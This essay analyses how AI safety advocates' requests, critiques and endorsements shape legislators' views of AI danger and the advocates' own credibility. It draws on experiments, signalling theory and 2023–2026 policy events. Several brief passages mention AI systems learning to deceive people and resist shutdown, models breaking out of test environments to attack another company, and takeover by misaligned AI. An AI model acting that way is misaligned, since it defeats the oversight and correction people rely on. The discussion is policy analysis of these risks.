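A legislator who can't judge how dangerous frontier AI is may judge by what safety advocates ask for. If they specify acceptable rules, she might conclude that a modest request means a modest danger, or that AI would be safe once the rules were adopted. If they critique proposals, she might conclude that nothing would satisfy a constant critic, or that fixing the flaw a critic named had solved the problem.

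Many legislators have little to go on besides what advocates tell them. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes briefings she gave UK parliamentarians for ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. By her estimate, 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems.

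American advocates tell similar stories. Orpheus and hath, in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, discuss the 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023, when few offices had settled views on AI policy. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes Jason Green-Lowe's account of his own meetings in Washington. In December 2024 at least five congressional offices were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. (All of these people are advocates, and they chose which conversations to report.)

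### What experiments on legislators have measured

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what gets legislators to pay attention to AI. Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021 and randomly varied the content. Some emails told a story, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails gave only background on the think tank.

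The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, add that offices in states without AI laws were more likely to engage.

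A click shows that a reader was interested, but not what they came to believe. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use policy that also have this limit. Each trial sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to federal and state policymakers who already had a record on the subject.

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) studied whether legislators supported particular bills, which is closer to belief. He gave policy research to randomly chosen members of a Southern state legislature, meeting about 75 of them and preparing briefings on 16 real bills. According to a Niskanen Center summary, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, and those cues improve when the colleagues learn more. If so, mistakes can probably spread the same way. A member who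 is trusted on AI and believes audits would deal with the danger may pass that belief to colleagues no advocate has met.

None of these experiments measured how serious legislators thought a danger was after hearing different requests. The evidence on that comes from experiments on the public, mostly about climate change, and from advocates' accounts.

### Small requests and large dangers

People can reasonably infer how serious a danger is from what those warning about it ask for. Engineers ask for an evacuation when they think a dam is about to burst. If they ask for an annual report instead, people downstream will relax.

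Suppose a legislator thinks a safety group is equally likely to believe that the danger is extreme or that it is mild. She expects a group that believes the danger is extreme to ask for modest rules 40% of the time and otherwise to demand a halt. She expects a group that believes the danger is mild to ask for modest rules 90% of the time. If the group asks for modest rules, she should lower the probability that it believes the danger is extreme from 50% to 31%.

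But suppose she knows that even very frightened groups ask for modest rules 80% of the time, because they expect Congress to reject anything stronger. Her estimate then falls only to 47%. An advocate can therefore prevent most of the misunderstanding by explaining why the request is small.

ControlAI's campaign combined a severe warning with a mild request. From September 2024 the group asked UK parliamentarians to support a statement that cited experts' warnings of extinction from AI but called only for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025 about one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported it, and by February 2026 it had more than 100 supporters.

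Some MPs later used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition on superintelligence, so they evidently hadn't inferred from the mild request that the danger was mild. However, ControlAI had no comparison group, and it argued for a prohibition in later conversations with the same people. If it had asked for one from the start, parliamentarians might have learned more about the risk, or very few might have signed.

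### Solution aversion

Advocates who ask for more run a different risk, solution aversion, which is the tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes the proposed remedy. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this idea in four studies of the public. Three used surveys and experiments to examine why Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats of environmental science. A review, *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?* (Rode and Ditto, 2021), reports that Republicans in the experimental work were less sceptical about climate change after reading about a free-market solution than after reading about government regulation.

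The fourth study, on crime and gun control, found the same tendency in people with more liberal views, so the effect isn't limited to conservatives or to climate change. In Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), Troy Campbell explained that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem".

A legislator who hears that AI could kill everyone, and that preventing this requires a federal agency with power over the whole software industry, may find it easier to doubt the danger than to accept the agency. She might then take the danger more seriously if the request were modest, which is the reverse of the dam example. Both effects could occur in the same legislature, since people who dislike regulation would react against a drastic remedy, while people with no strong view might still take it as a sign of great danger.

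This may not fully apply to AI, because the participants weren't legislators and American climate politics was already deeply partisan. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* used a survey of 129 state legislators and four case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to examine how partisanship takes root in AI policy, which had looked bipartisan at first. García Martínez generally found that UK parties reacted similarly, despite expecting them to differ. A member's background, such as training in computer science or earlier work on environmental problems, seemed to matter more than party. Solution aversion will probably matter more if AI regulation becomes a clearer party issue.

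Specifying acceptable rules can reduce or increase solution aversion. An advocate who says that a rule would cover only a few companies spending billions on AI may reassure someone who had imagined licences for every programmer. Proposing a hundred pages of new federal powers would alarm the same person. An advocate who only criticises a weak bill leaves legislators to imagine the remedy, and they may imagine one the advocate doesn't want.

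### Warnings with something to do

Halfway through one of García Martínez's briefings, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" He added that he could go home very aware and still not know what to do. She began raising possible next steps earlier in her meetings.

Much of the research on the public supports her. Rode and Ditto cite a meta-analysis which found that frightening messages changed attitudes, especially when people also learned that they could do something effective about the danger. Experiments on climate change are less consistent. Hornsey, Fielding and colleagues found that an optimistic message made people more hopeful but no more motivated to act, and lowered their estimate of the risk. Other experiments found that hope increased support for climate policy. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer,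 Abeles and colleagues (2021) also describe psychologists as divided over the effect of combining dire consequences with possible solutions in a message.

The finding about lower perceived risk should worry advocates who present their rules as a solution. They can avoid some of the problem by distinguishing what the legislator can do from what the rules would achieve. For example, she could sponsor an audit requirement next month, but even if it passed, nobody could guarantee control of a superintelligent system.

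An advocate can also answer the parliamentarian's question without having settled the details of a law. One MP can't set a compute threshold, but he can put a question to a minister, introduce a colleague or sponsor an event, and the advocate can suggest any of these.

### Acceptable rules and sufficient rules

When a group promises to support a bill if the sponsors change three clauses, it is claiming that the changed bill would be better than no bill. A legislator can easily take this to mean that the changed bill would make AI safe enough, because in most fields a company that meets the safety rules may go ahead, and people assume that its product is safe enough. The September 2026 letter called its demands the "minimum threshold", which showed that its signers wanted more, but the phrase doesn't describe the danger that would remain if Congress met those demands.

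Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to prevent this misunderstanding in 2023. He was promoting responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company commits to safeguards for particular levels of capability and says when it would stop. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause now. He estimated a 10 to 90% chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, if developers built such AI fairly soon on the current course.

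He backed the weaker measure because people who thought the risks were small or distant could also accept it. He wrote that agreeing on some conditions that would justify a pause didn't rule out others. He recognised that governments might treat company policies as enough, or copy them into law, and said that regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter. California's SB 53 later came close to copying company policies into law, but Scott Wiener had tried a stricter bill first, so SB 53 isn't evidence that he thought those policies were enough.

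PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier AI and includes that aim in its requests to policymakers. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of the group's conference and lobbying, lists the group's requests as a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI, public statements about extinction risk, and support for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill for a federal testing programme. A staffer who hears all three in one meeting can't easily conclude that PauseAI thinks tests would be enough. The attendee found the meetings with staff hard to evaluate but saw some signs of engagement, including useful questions.

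Advocates may fear that admitting a rule's limits will lose it votes. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a meta-analysis of studies of the public, found that evidence that a policy works increases support for it. Evidence that a policy doesn't work appeared to reduce support, but after the researchers removed studies at high risk of bias, the estimated reduction was only 0.08 of a standard deviation, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.03. That estimate is based on three results and 1,198 people, so a modest loss is still possible. Saying that a rule leaves some danger is also milder than saying it fails.

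### Critics who object to everything

Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them from theft. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wanted an indefinite pause on progress towards AI smarter than humans, could have rejected the whole exercise.

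MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* goes through the government's requests one at a time and calls most of them "fine asks". It describes reporting to governments as clearly good, and tests as at least harmless and useful mainly because they might show sooner that a shutdown is necessary. It then lists what governments should do beyond asking for policies, including monitoring chips, halting the development of better ones, having independent actuaries assess each company's risk, and planning for the day when a company says it can't safely continue.

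Soares also reviewed six companies' answers and would have given them all an F. He still ranked them, with Anthropic's policy best and Meta's worst, and noted that some of the Fs were much higher than others. An official could learn from this that moving from Meta's policy to Anthropic's would be an improvement but would still leave an unacceptable danger.

Soares said that any technical work that moved closer to smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk, so a legislator who concluded that no company policy would satisfy him would be right. But a legislator who hears only objections can't tell a critic who shares Soares's view from one who would be content with a better audit. She may also decide that the critic just dislikes technology, and learn nothing about the danger.

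García Martínez recommends telling policymakers which parts of a proposal are essential and which the advocate would concede. In her example, someone who prefers a carbon tax to tradable emission permits, but thinks both could work, should be ready to accept either. Similarly, an advocate who opposes five clauses of an AI bill could say that two would make the bill worse than no bill and the other three are only disappointing.

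### Flaws and patches

Lawmakers tend to raise AI problems one at a time, and many of these seem to have their own remedies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House subcommittee roundtable that April. Rep. James Walkinshaw was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data. Rep. William Timmons asked about banning AI systems from using a person's likeness in pornography. Rep. John McGuire worried that a model might reach a "moral" conclusion against lethal action and stop American forces from taking it.

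Narrow rules could do much to reduce data leaks and faked pornography. McGuire's worry is harder to address with a rule. Congress could require military models to follow lawful orders, but this would work only if developers know how to make a model do so reliably.

García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. Deception comes from training, and experts don't know how to prevent it, so a law can't just order engineers to take it out, as it could if they had written it into the software. The law can only require companies to look for deception and set out what they must do when they find it. If a critic complains that a bill includes no test for deception without explaining this, legislators may add a test and think they have dealt with the problem.

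For a similar reason, Soares objected to one of the UK government's nine requests, which was for research to "identify and address" emerging risks. He thought this wording suggested that companies would watch for bad behaviour, fix it and carry on, but he expected that the whole current approach to AI would have to be abandoned before superintelligence. He preferred to ask for research on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), because that wording allowed for the possibility that no fix would work.

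One way to turn a legislator's attention from a proposed fix to the underlying problem is to ask what could still go wrong if every company obeyed the rule. In *Side effects may include*, people rated a policy lower after listing its possible consequences, in all seven policy areas tested. The study didn't test whether they then understood the underlying problem better, or whether legislators would respond the same way. But the question takes only a minute, and it lets the legislator find gaps in the rule herself.

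A patch to a bill, such as requiring an auditor to judge whether a safety plan is adequate, can benefit the public even if the sponsor misunderstands why it helps.

### One statement in three versions

Suppose a bill would require large AI developers to publish a safety plan and pay an outside auditor to check each year that they followed it. An advocate has time to give a legislator a few sentences. Critique alone might look like this.

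> This bill won't protect the public from a catastrophe. Companies would write their own safety plans, and auditors would check only whether the companies had followed them. A company with a useless plan could pass every audit. Please vote no.

The legislator learns about a real defect, and she can repeat the point about useless plans to a colleague. She'll probably offer to fix the audit clause. If the advocate then objects to something else, the legislator may decide that nothing would satisfy the group. She has also learned very little about what the catastrophe would be. If the advocate only specified acceptable rules, the legislator's staff would have more to work with.

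> We will support this bill if auditors also judge whether each safety plan is adequate, companies report serious incidents within 72 hours, and states can keep stronger laws.

Everything here could appear in a letter about food safety. A policymaker who made all three changes could reasonably believe that the group now considered AI safe. The last version includes the criticism and the conditions, and also explains what danger would remain.

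> As written, this bill would let a company with a useless safety plan pass every audit. We will support it if it is changed so that auditors also judge whether each plan is adequate, companies report serious incidents within 72 hours, and states can keep stronger laws. Those changes would help the government notice a dangerous model sooner, but they would not make it safe to build AI far more capable than people. Nobody knows how to keep such AI under human control, and losing control could kill everyone. We will keep asking Congress to let the government stop training when a company can't show that it controls its models, but we would support the amended bill without that power.

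In the final sentence, the group tells the sponsor that its support doesn't depend on the power to stop training. That makes the promise more useful to her, but the group gives up some leverage over a provision it badly wants. A group that would oppose the bill without that power should say so instead.

This version is also several times longer than the specification, and García Martínez found that parliamentarians are reluctant to speak about an argument they can't easily recall. The point most worth remembering could fit in a single line, such as "this bill would help us see the danger sooner, but it wouldn't remove it".

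Asking for a power to stop training is risky because of solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem when one dislikes the proposed solution. A legislator who was ready to vote for audits might be put off by the request and start to doubt the danger too. If the advocate gives only the warning, the legislator might ask what she is supposed to do about it.

Nobody has compared how statements like these affect legislators. Researchers could send them to randomly chosen offices, as Schiff and Schiff did with their emails, and then ask the recipients how serious they think the danger is and what they would expect to do about AI after the bill had passed.

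## What each approach does to advocates' credibility

A legislator who hears one of those statements also forms an opinion of the group behind it. She may doubt that its staff understand AI or know how to write a law. She may think they are knowledgeable but not honest about what they want. Or she may trust their knowledge and honesty but doubt that their support would win her any votes.

A group can satisfy her on one of these points and fail on another. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) knew enough to write a full statute, which made clear what it wanted, but CAIP was too small to bring a sponsor much support. In 2024, OpenAI had expertise and influence, but Scott Wiener had to guess what changes to SB 1047 it would accept.

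### Whether advocates know the subject

Critique is a fairly safe way to show expertise. If an advocate points out that auditors would check only whether a company followed its own plan, she has clearly read the bill and thought about how a company could evade it. She can also stick to the clauses she understands.

Advocates who draft a whole bill have to cover administrative law, penalties and court procedure as well as AI, and hostile readers will look for the weakest clause. One of the easiest targets in CAIP's bill was the clause on reissuing rejected rules, which had little to do with AI. A group that corrects its draft, as CAIP did a year later, shows that it listens, but opponents can keep quoting the old version.

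The closest research on how people judge critics and proposers comes from workplaces. Psychologists distinguish promotive voice (suggesting improvements) from prohibitive voice (warning about practices that could do harm). In *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017) combined earlier studies and found that employees who made more suggestions tended to perform better at their jobs, while those who gave more warnings tended to perform worse. The two kinds of comment also differed in how closely they were associated with a leader's openness, so the listener may matter as well as the speaker.

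One possible reason is that warnings cause more bad feeling than suggestions do. Baker (2018) proposed in a doctoral dissertation that speaking up can damage a team by causing personal conflict, and that warnings are more likely to do this.

These findings apply only partly to politics. They are correlations, and perhaps people in failing teams have more to warn about. Job performance also isn't the same as credibility, since a manager can find an employee tiresome while knowing that she is right. People in an office mostly share the same goals, whereas some people in a legislature want a bill to fail and will welcome anyone who attacks it. The workplace results are probably most relevant to a group's relationship with a sponsor and her staff, who may work with the same advocates for years and get tired of hearing only criticism.

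### Whether advocates mean what they say

The 2023 letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months raised doubts about its signatories' sincerity. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes critics who noted that some prominent signatories of that letter, and of a later one comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, ran AI companies and could have paused their own work.

Other signatories meant different things by signing. Those interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (2023) agreed that some significant regulation was necessary but not on how strict it should be. Many wanted at least some limits on public access to AI models. One wanted strong rules for industry that would not restrict research, which is hard to reconcile with a halt to training. A legislator who read every signature as a firm demand for a pause would have misunderstood some of the signers.

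The economic theory of signalling explains why statements like these persuade so few doubters. A signal is informative only if it is harder or more expensive for insincere people to send than for sincere people. For example, a degree can show employers that an applicant is capable if less capable people find it harder to finish one.

Any group can say it favours sensible regulation, even one that plans to oppose every bill. Suppose a bill's sponsor thinks a group is equally likely to want a deal or no bill at all, and that 90% of each kind of group would say they favour sensible regulation. Hearing the group say this leaves her estimate of the chance that it wants a deal at 50%.

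Naming a concession is riskier for a group that wants no bill, because the sponsor might grant it. The group would then have to back the bill or publicly break its word. Suppose the sponsor thinks there is a 50% chance that a group wants a deal. If 60% of the groups that want a deal would publish an exact offer, but only 10% of the others would, then an exact offer raises that estimate to 86%. Anthropic's offer on SB 1047 was a weaker signal, because it left the company free to reject almost any compromise.

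Supporting an imperfect bill is even stronger evidence that a group wants a law, because few groups that secretly wanted none would give up their threat to oppose the bill and risk angering allies who wanted to keep fighting.

A safety group also takes a risk when it opposes a popular bill from a friendly sponsor, because it could lose access to her office. That risk gives the sponsor reason to think the objection is sincere, but she still can't tell whether the group would accept a better bill.

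### Conditions that grow

The same reasoning works against a group that adds conditions after a sponsor has met the first ones. Suppose one in ten of the groups that want a deal would do this, perhaps because they had missed something, while eight in ten of the groups that want no bill would. One new demand then lowers the sponsor's estimate of the chance that the group wants a deal from 86% to 43%, and a second lowers it to 9%. By then she may also have annoyed other supporters by changing the bill, and she can't easily change it back.

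A safety group may have honest reasons to ask for more than it first listed. The sponsor may have added something new, as Wiener did with his rules for auditors. The group could also reasonably want more in September 2026 than in June, after a summer of serious AI incidents. It can keep most of its credibility by explaining what has changed, and will be more convincing if it dated its original list and said at the time what would make it reconsider.

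A group that backs a bill and then campaigns for a stronger one hasn't changed its conditions, but the sponsor may feel cheated if she thought the first law would settle the matter. The group can prevent this by telling her at the start that it will seek a stronger law later.

The signers of the September 2026 letter may soon face a test of this kind. Suppose the full text of Rep. Lori Trahan's bill meets all three of their minimum conditions, but some signers refuse to support it because it doesn't protect whistleblowers, which wasn't one of the conditions. They could truthfully say they never promised to support a bill that met the minimum, but the next sponsor would have less reason to take such a list seriously.

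### Whether advocates can deliver

Advocates who oppose a proposal can prove their strength by defeating it. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws left little doubt that the coalition opposing it had support. Advocates who offer to back a bill have a harder time proving how much their support would help, because the sponsor has to make concessions before finding out.

She may also find that the group speaks only for itself. Anthropic's cautious approval of the amended SB 1047 didn't lead OpenAI or the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to support the bill.

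A joint letter should help with this, since 20 groups can bring a sponsor more support than one can. But Public Knowledge had also endorsed a bill without the federal floor that the September letter asked for, so Trahan can't be sure the signers would all act together even if she met every condition. The coalition could tell her which groups would endorse the bill, which would lobby undecided members and which would only stay neutral. A small group that promises neutrality and keeps its promise may be more useful to her than one that promises a coalition it can't hold together.

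### Moderates and radicals

Advocates can also divide the work, so that one group demands a halt while another negotiates over audits, and each keeps its own message. The main danger is that a bill's sponsor treats them as a single movement. If she meets the moderates' conditions and the radicals then denounce the bill, she may conclude that the movement has added conditions, even though each group has been consistent.

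Radicals might also make moderates look more reasonable. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for any change in support for moderates that radicals cause. It is positive if moderates gain by contrast and negative if people blame them for what the radicals do.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. In the larger one, participants read about a climate group and then about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's aim and tactics. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees'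 cars.

Support for the moderate group averaged 73.15 out of 100 when the first group used radical tactics, compared with 69.31 when the first group used peaceful ones. Participants were also slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. An experiment on animal rights groups also found a small gain in support. But a radical aim didn't significantly affect support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people trust actions more than stated aims, because groups often word their aims to make a good impression. That fits signalling theory, though the experiments didn't test the explanation.

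The radical group lost support, whether its aims or its tactics were radical. The experiments may also exaggerate the moderates' gain, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes the contrast sharper than it would be in ordinary life.

A field study found a similar effect. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports on a survey of 1,415 people before and after the campaign. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

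The UN climate conference COP27 was at about the same time, so some of the rise may have come from general climate news. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more likely to have become supportive of climate policies. Social Change Lab also saw weak signs of polarisation, with people who already disliked climate groups becoming slightly less supportive of climate policy.

Other studies are less encouraging for moderates. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, showed people fictitious newspaper articles about environmental protests. In a British experiment, support for a peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the other group was violent. In an American one, it rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which could have been chance. However, Americans who already sympathised with the cause reacted more favourably to the moderates. Joly,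 Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, asked 1,698 people in Germany about a protest that either stayed in a park or blocked a street. Blocking the street lowered support for the protesters' actions from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale, but it didn't change support for their demands or feelings about the more moderate group Fridays for Future.

Radical protest seems to do little harm to the cause itself. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more experiments in which extreme tactics put people off the activists, with no evidence of lower support for climate action. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that Just Stop Oil hadn't turned the public or policymakers against Britain's Net Zero policies, but they called its effect on support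 for the climate movement "more ambiguous".

This effect probably won't help AI safety groups much. Most groups that want a halt are radical in their aims but use ordinary tactics, such as advertising and meetings with congressional staff. If the experiments are a guide, such groups do little to help or hurt a group that wants audits. The experiments also give no reason to turn to vandalism, since groups that do so lose support and may harden sceptics' views. All of these surveys and experiments measured the public's reactions, while the audit groups mostly need to persuade legislators.

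### Leicht's argument about the pause

Leicht doubts that the effect can work for an AI pause, because he thinks it needs moderates who share the radicals' broad goals and propose milder means. When Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data centre moratorium in March 2026, moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected its whole premise within hours, in attacks that included "idiocy" and "China First". Sen. Elissa Slotkin had her own AI proposal, but it hardly seemed to address the same problems.

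He adds that a watered-down version of the radicals' message could be useless to safety groups. A climate campaigner will usually welcome a moderate who adopts any policy that cuts emissions, but a moderate who borrows from the campaign for an AI pause will probably take its popular worries about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk.

He also expects lawmakers to condemn the pause because doing so is an easy way to show that their own proposals aren't hostile to technology or growth. Signalling theory suggests that this shouldn't impress anyone much, since a lawmaker with no interest in safety can condemn a pause just as easily. But if the lawmaker's own proposal contains real safety rules, and condemning the pause makes it easier to pass, then pause advocates have helped. Leicht says they can't have intended this, but it is quite close to a positive radical flank effect.

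Later events have weakened his claim that the movement has no friendly moderates. In July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed an emergency power to suspend work on a dangerous model, which is much milder than a general halt but comes from a similar fear.

The September letter is clearer evidence about advocacy groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signers told senators that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, none of which is a radical AI group. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, also signed, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though only as an individual.

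The signers share a belief about the danger, but Warner and Fetterman could accept that belief and still reject the view that development should stop. The letter also doesn't show that calls for a pause made anyone more willing to support audits. Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model and the summer's incidents could have led to both the FRONTIER Act and the letter even if nobody had proposed a moratorium.

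Bourgon probably lost some standing among other supporters of a halt by signing, since they may think he settled for too little. That gives legislators a reason to believe he meant it. But his signature also makes it harder to tell moderates from radicals. Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents convince the public that two factions are one, the moderates' advantage could shrink or reverse. An industry lobbyist could now tell a senator that the audit groups and the people who want to stop AI sign the same letters. The audit groups could answer that the letter doesn't ask for a halt.

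### False alarms and failed rules

If a group opposes nearly every bill, a legislator learns little from its opposition. Suppose she thinks 30% of AI bills would do more harm than good. If a group opposes 90% of the harmful bills and 20% of the rest, its opposition to a bill raises her estimate of the chance that the bill is harmful from 30% to 66%. If the group still opposes 90% of the harmful bills but also opposes 80% of the rest, its opposition raises her estimate only to 33%.

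Warnings about AI itself can lose their force in a similar way. Companies have released many systems more powerful than GPT-4 since the 2023 letter called for a pause, and no catastrophe has followed, so sceptics can call the letter a false alarm. That isn't quite fair, because a real danger can take years to cause harm. If the chance of disaster were 10% a year, there would still be a 73% chance of three years without one. But a legislator who remembers the letter as a prediction may discount the next warning.

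Advocates can reduce this problem by saying how likely they think a disaster is and by also warning about smaller events that people can check. Someone who warned in 2025 that models might break out of a test environment and attack another company would have looked well informed in July 2026, and legislators would have had a reason to listen to that person about worse dangers.

Endorsing a rule that then fails can damage advocates' credibility just as much. Suppose an audit law lowers the chance of a serious AI incident from 10% a year to 7%. The law is clearly useful, but it still leaves a 52% chance of at least one serious incident within ten years. If one happens, opponents will say that safety groups promised the audits would work. Companies may say that they followed the rules the groups had asked for.

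When a group endorses a bill, it can prepare for disappointing results by saying what the law should achieve and what would count as failure, such as auditors who never find a plan inadequate. It can also promise to publish its own review after two years. If the law disappoints, the group can be the first to say so. Admitting that it expected too much would still be embarrassing, but less so than defending a law that everyone could see had failed.

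Even so, sticking to critique is often safer for a group's reputation. If the group opposes a weak bill that passes and disappoints, it can say it warned everyone. If it endorsed the bill, it shares the blame, and it gets no credit for the disasters the law prevented, because nobody will know about them. This risk makes an endorsement more convincing, but it also gives staff a reason to oppose bills they privately think would help.
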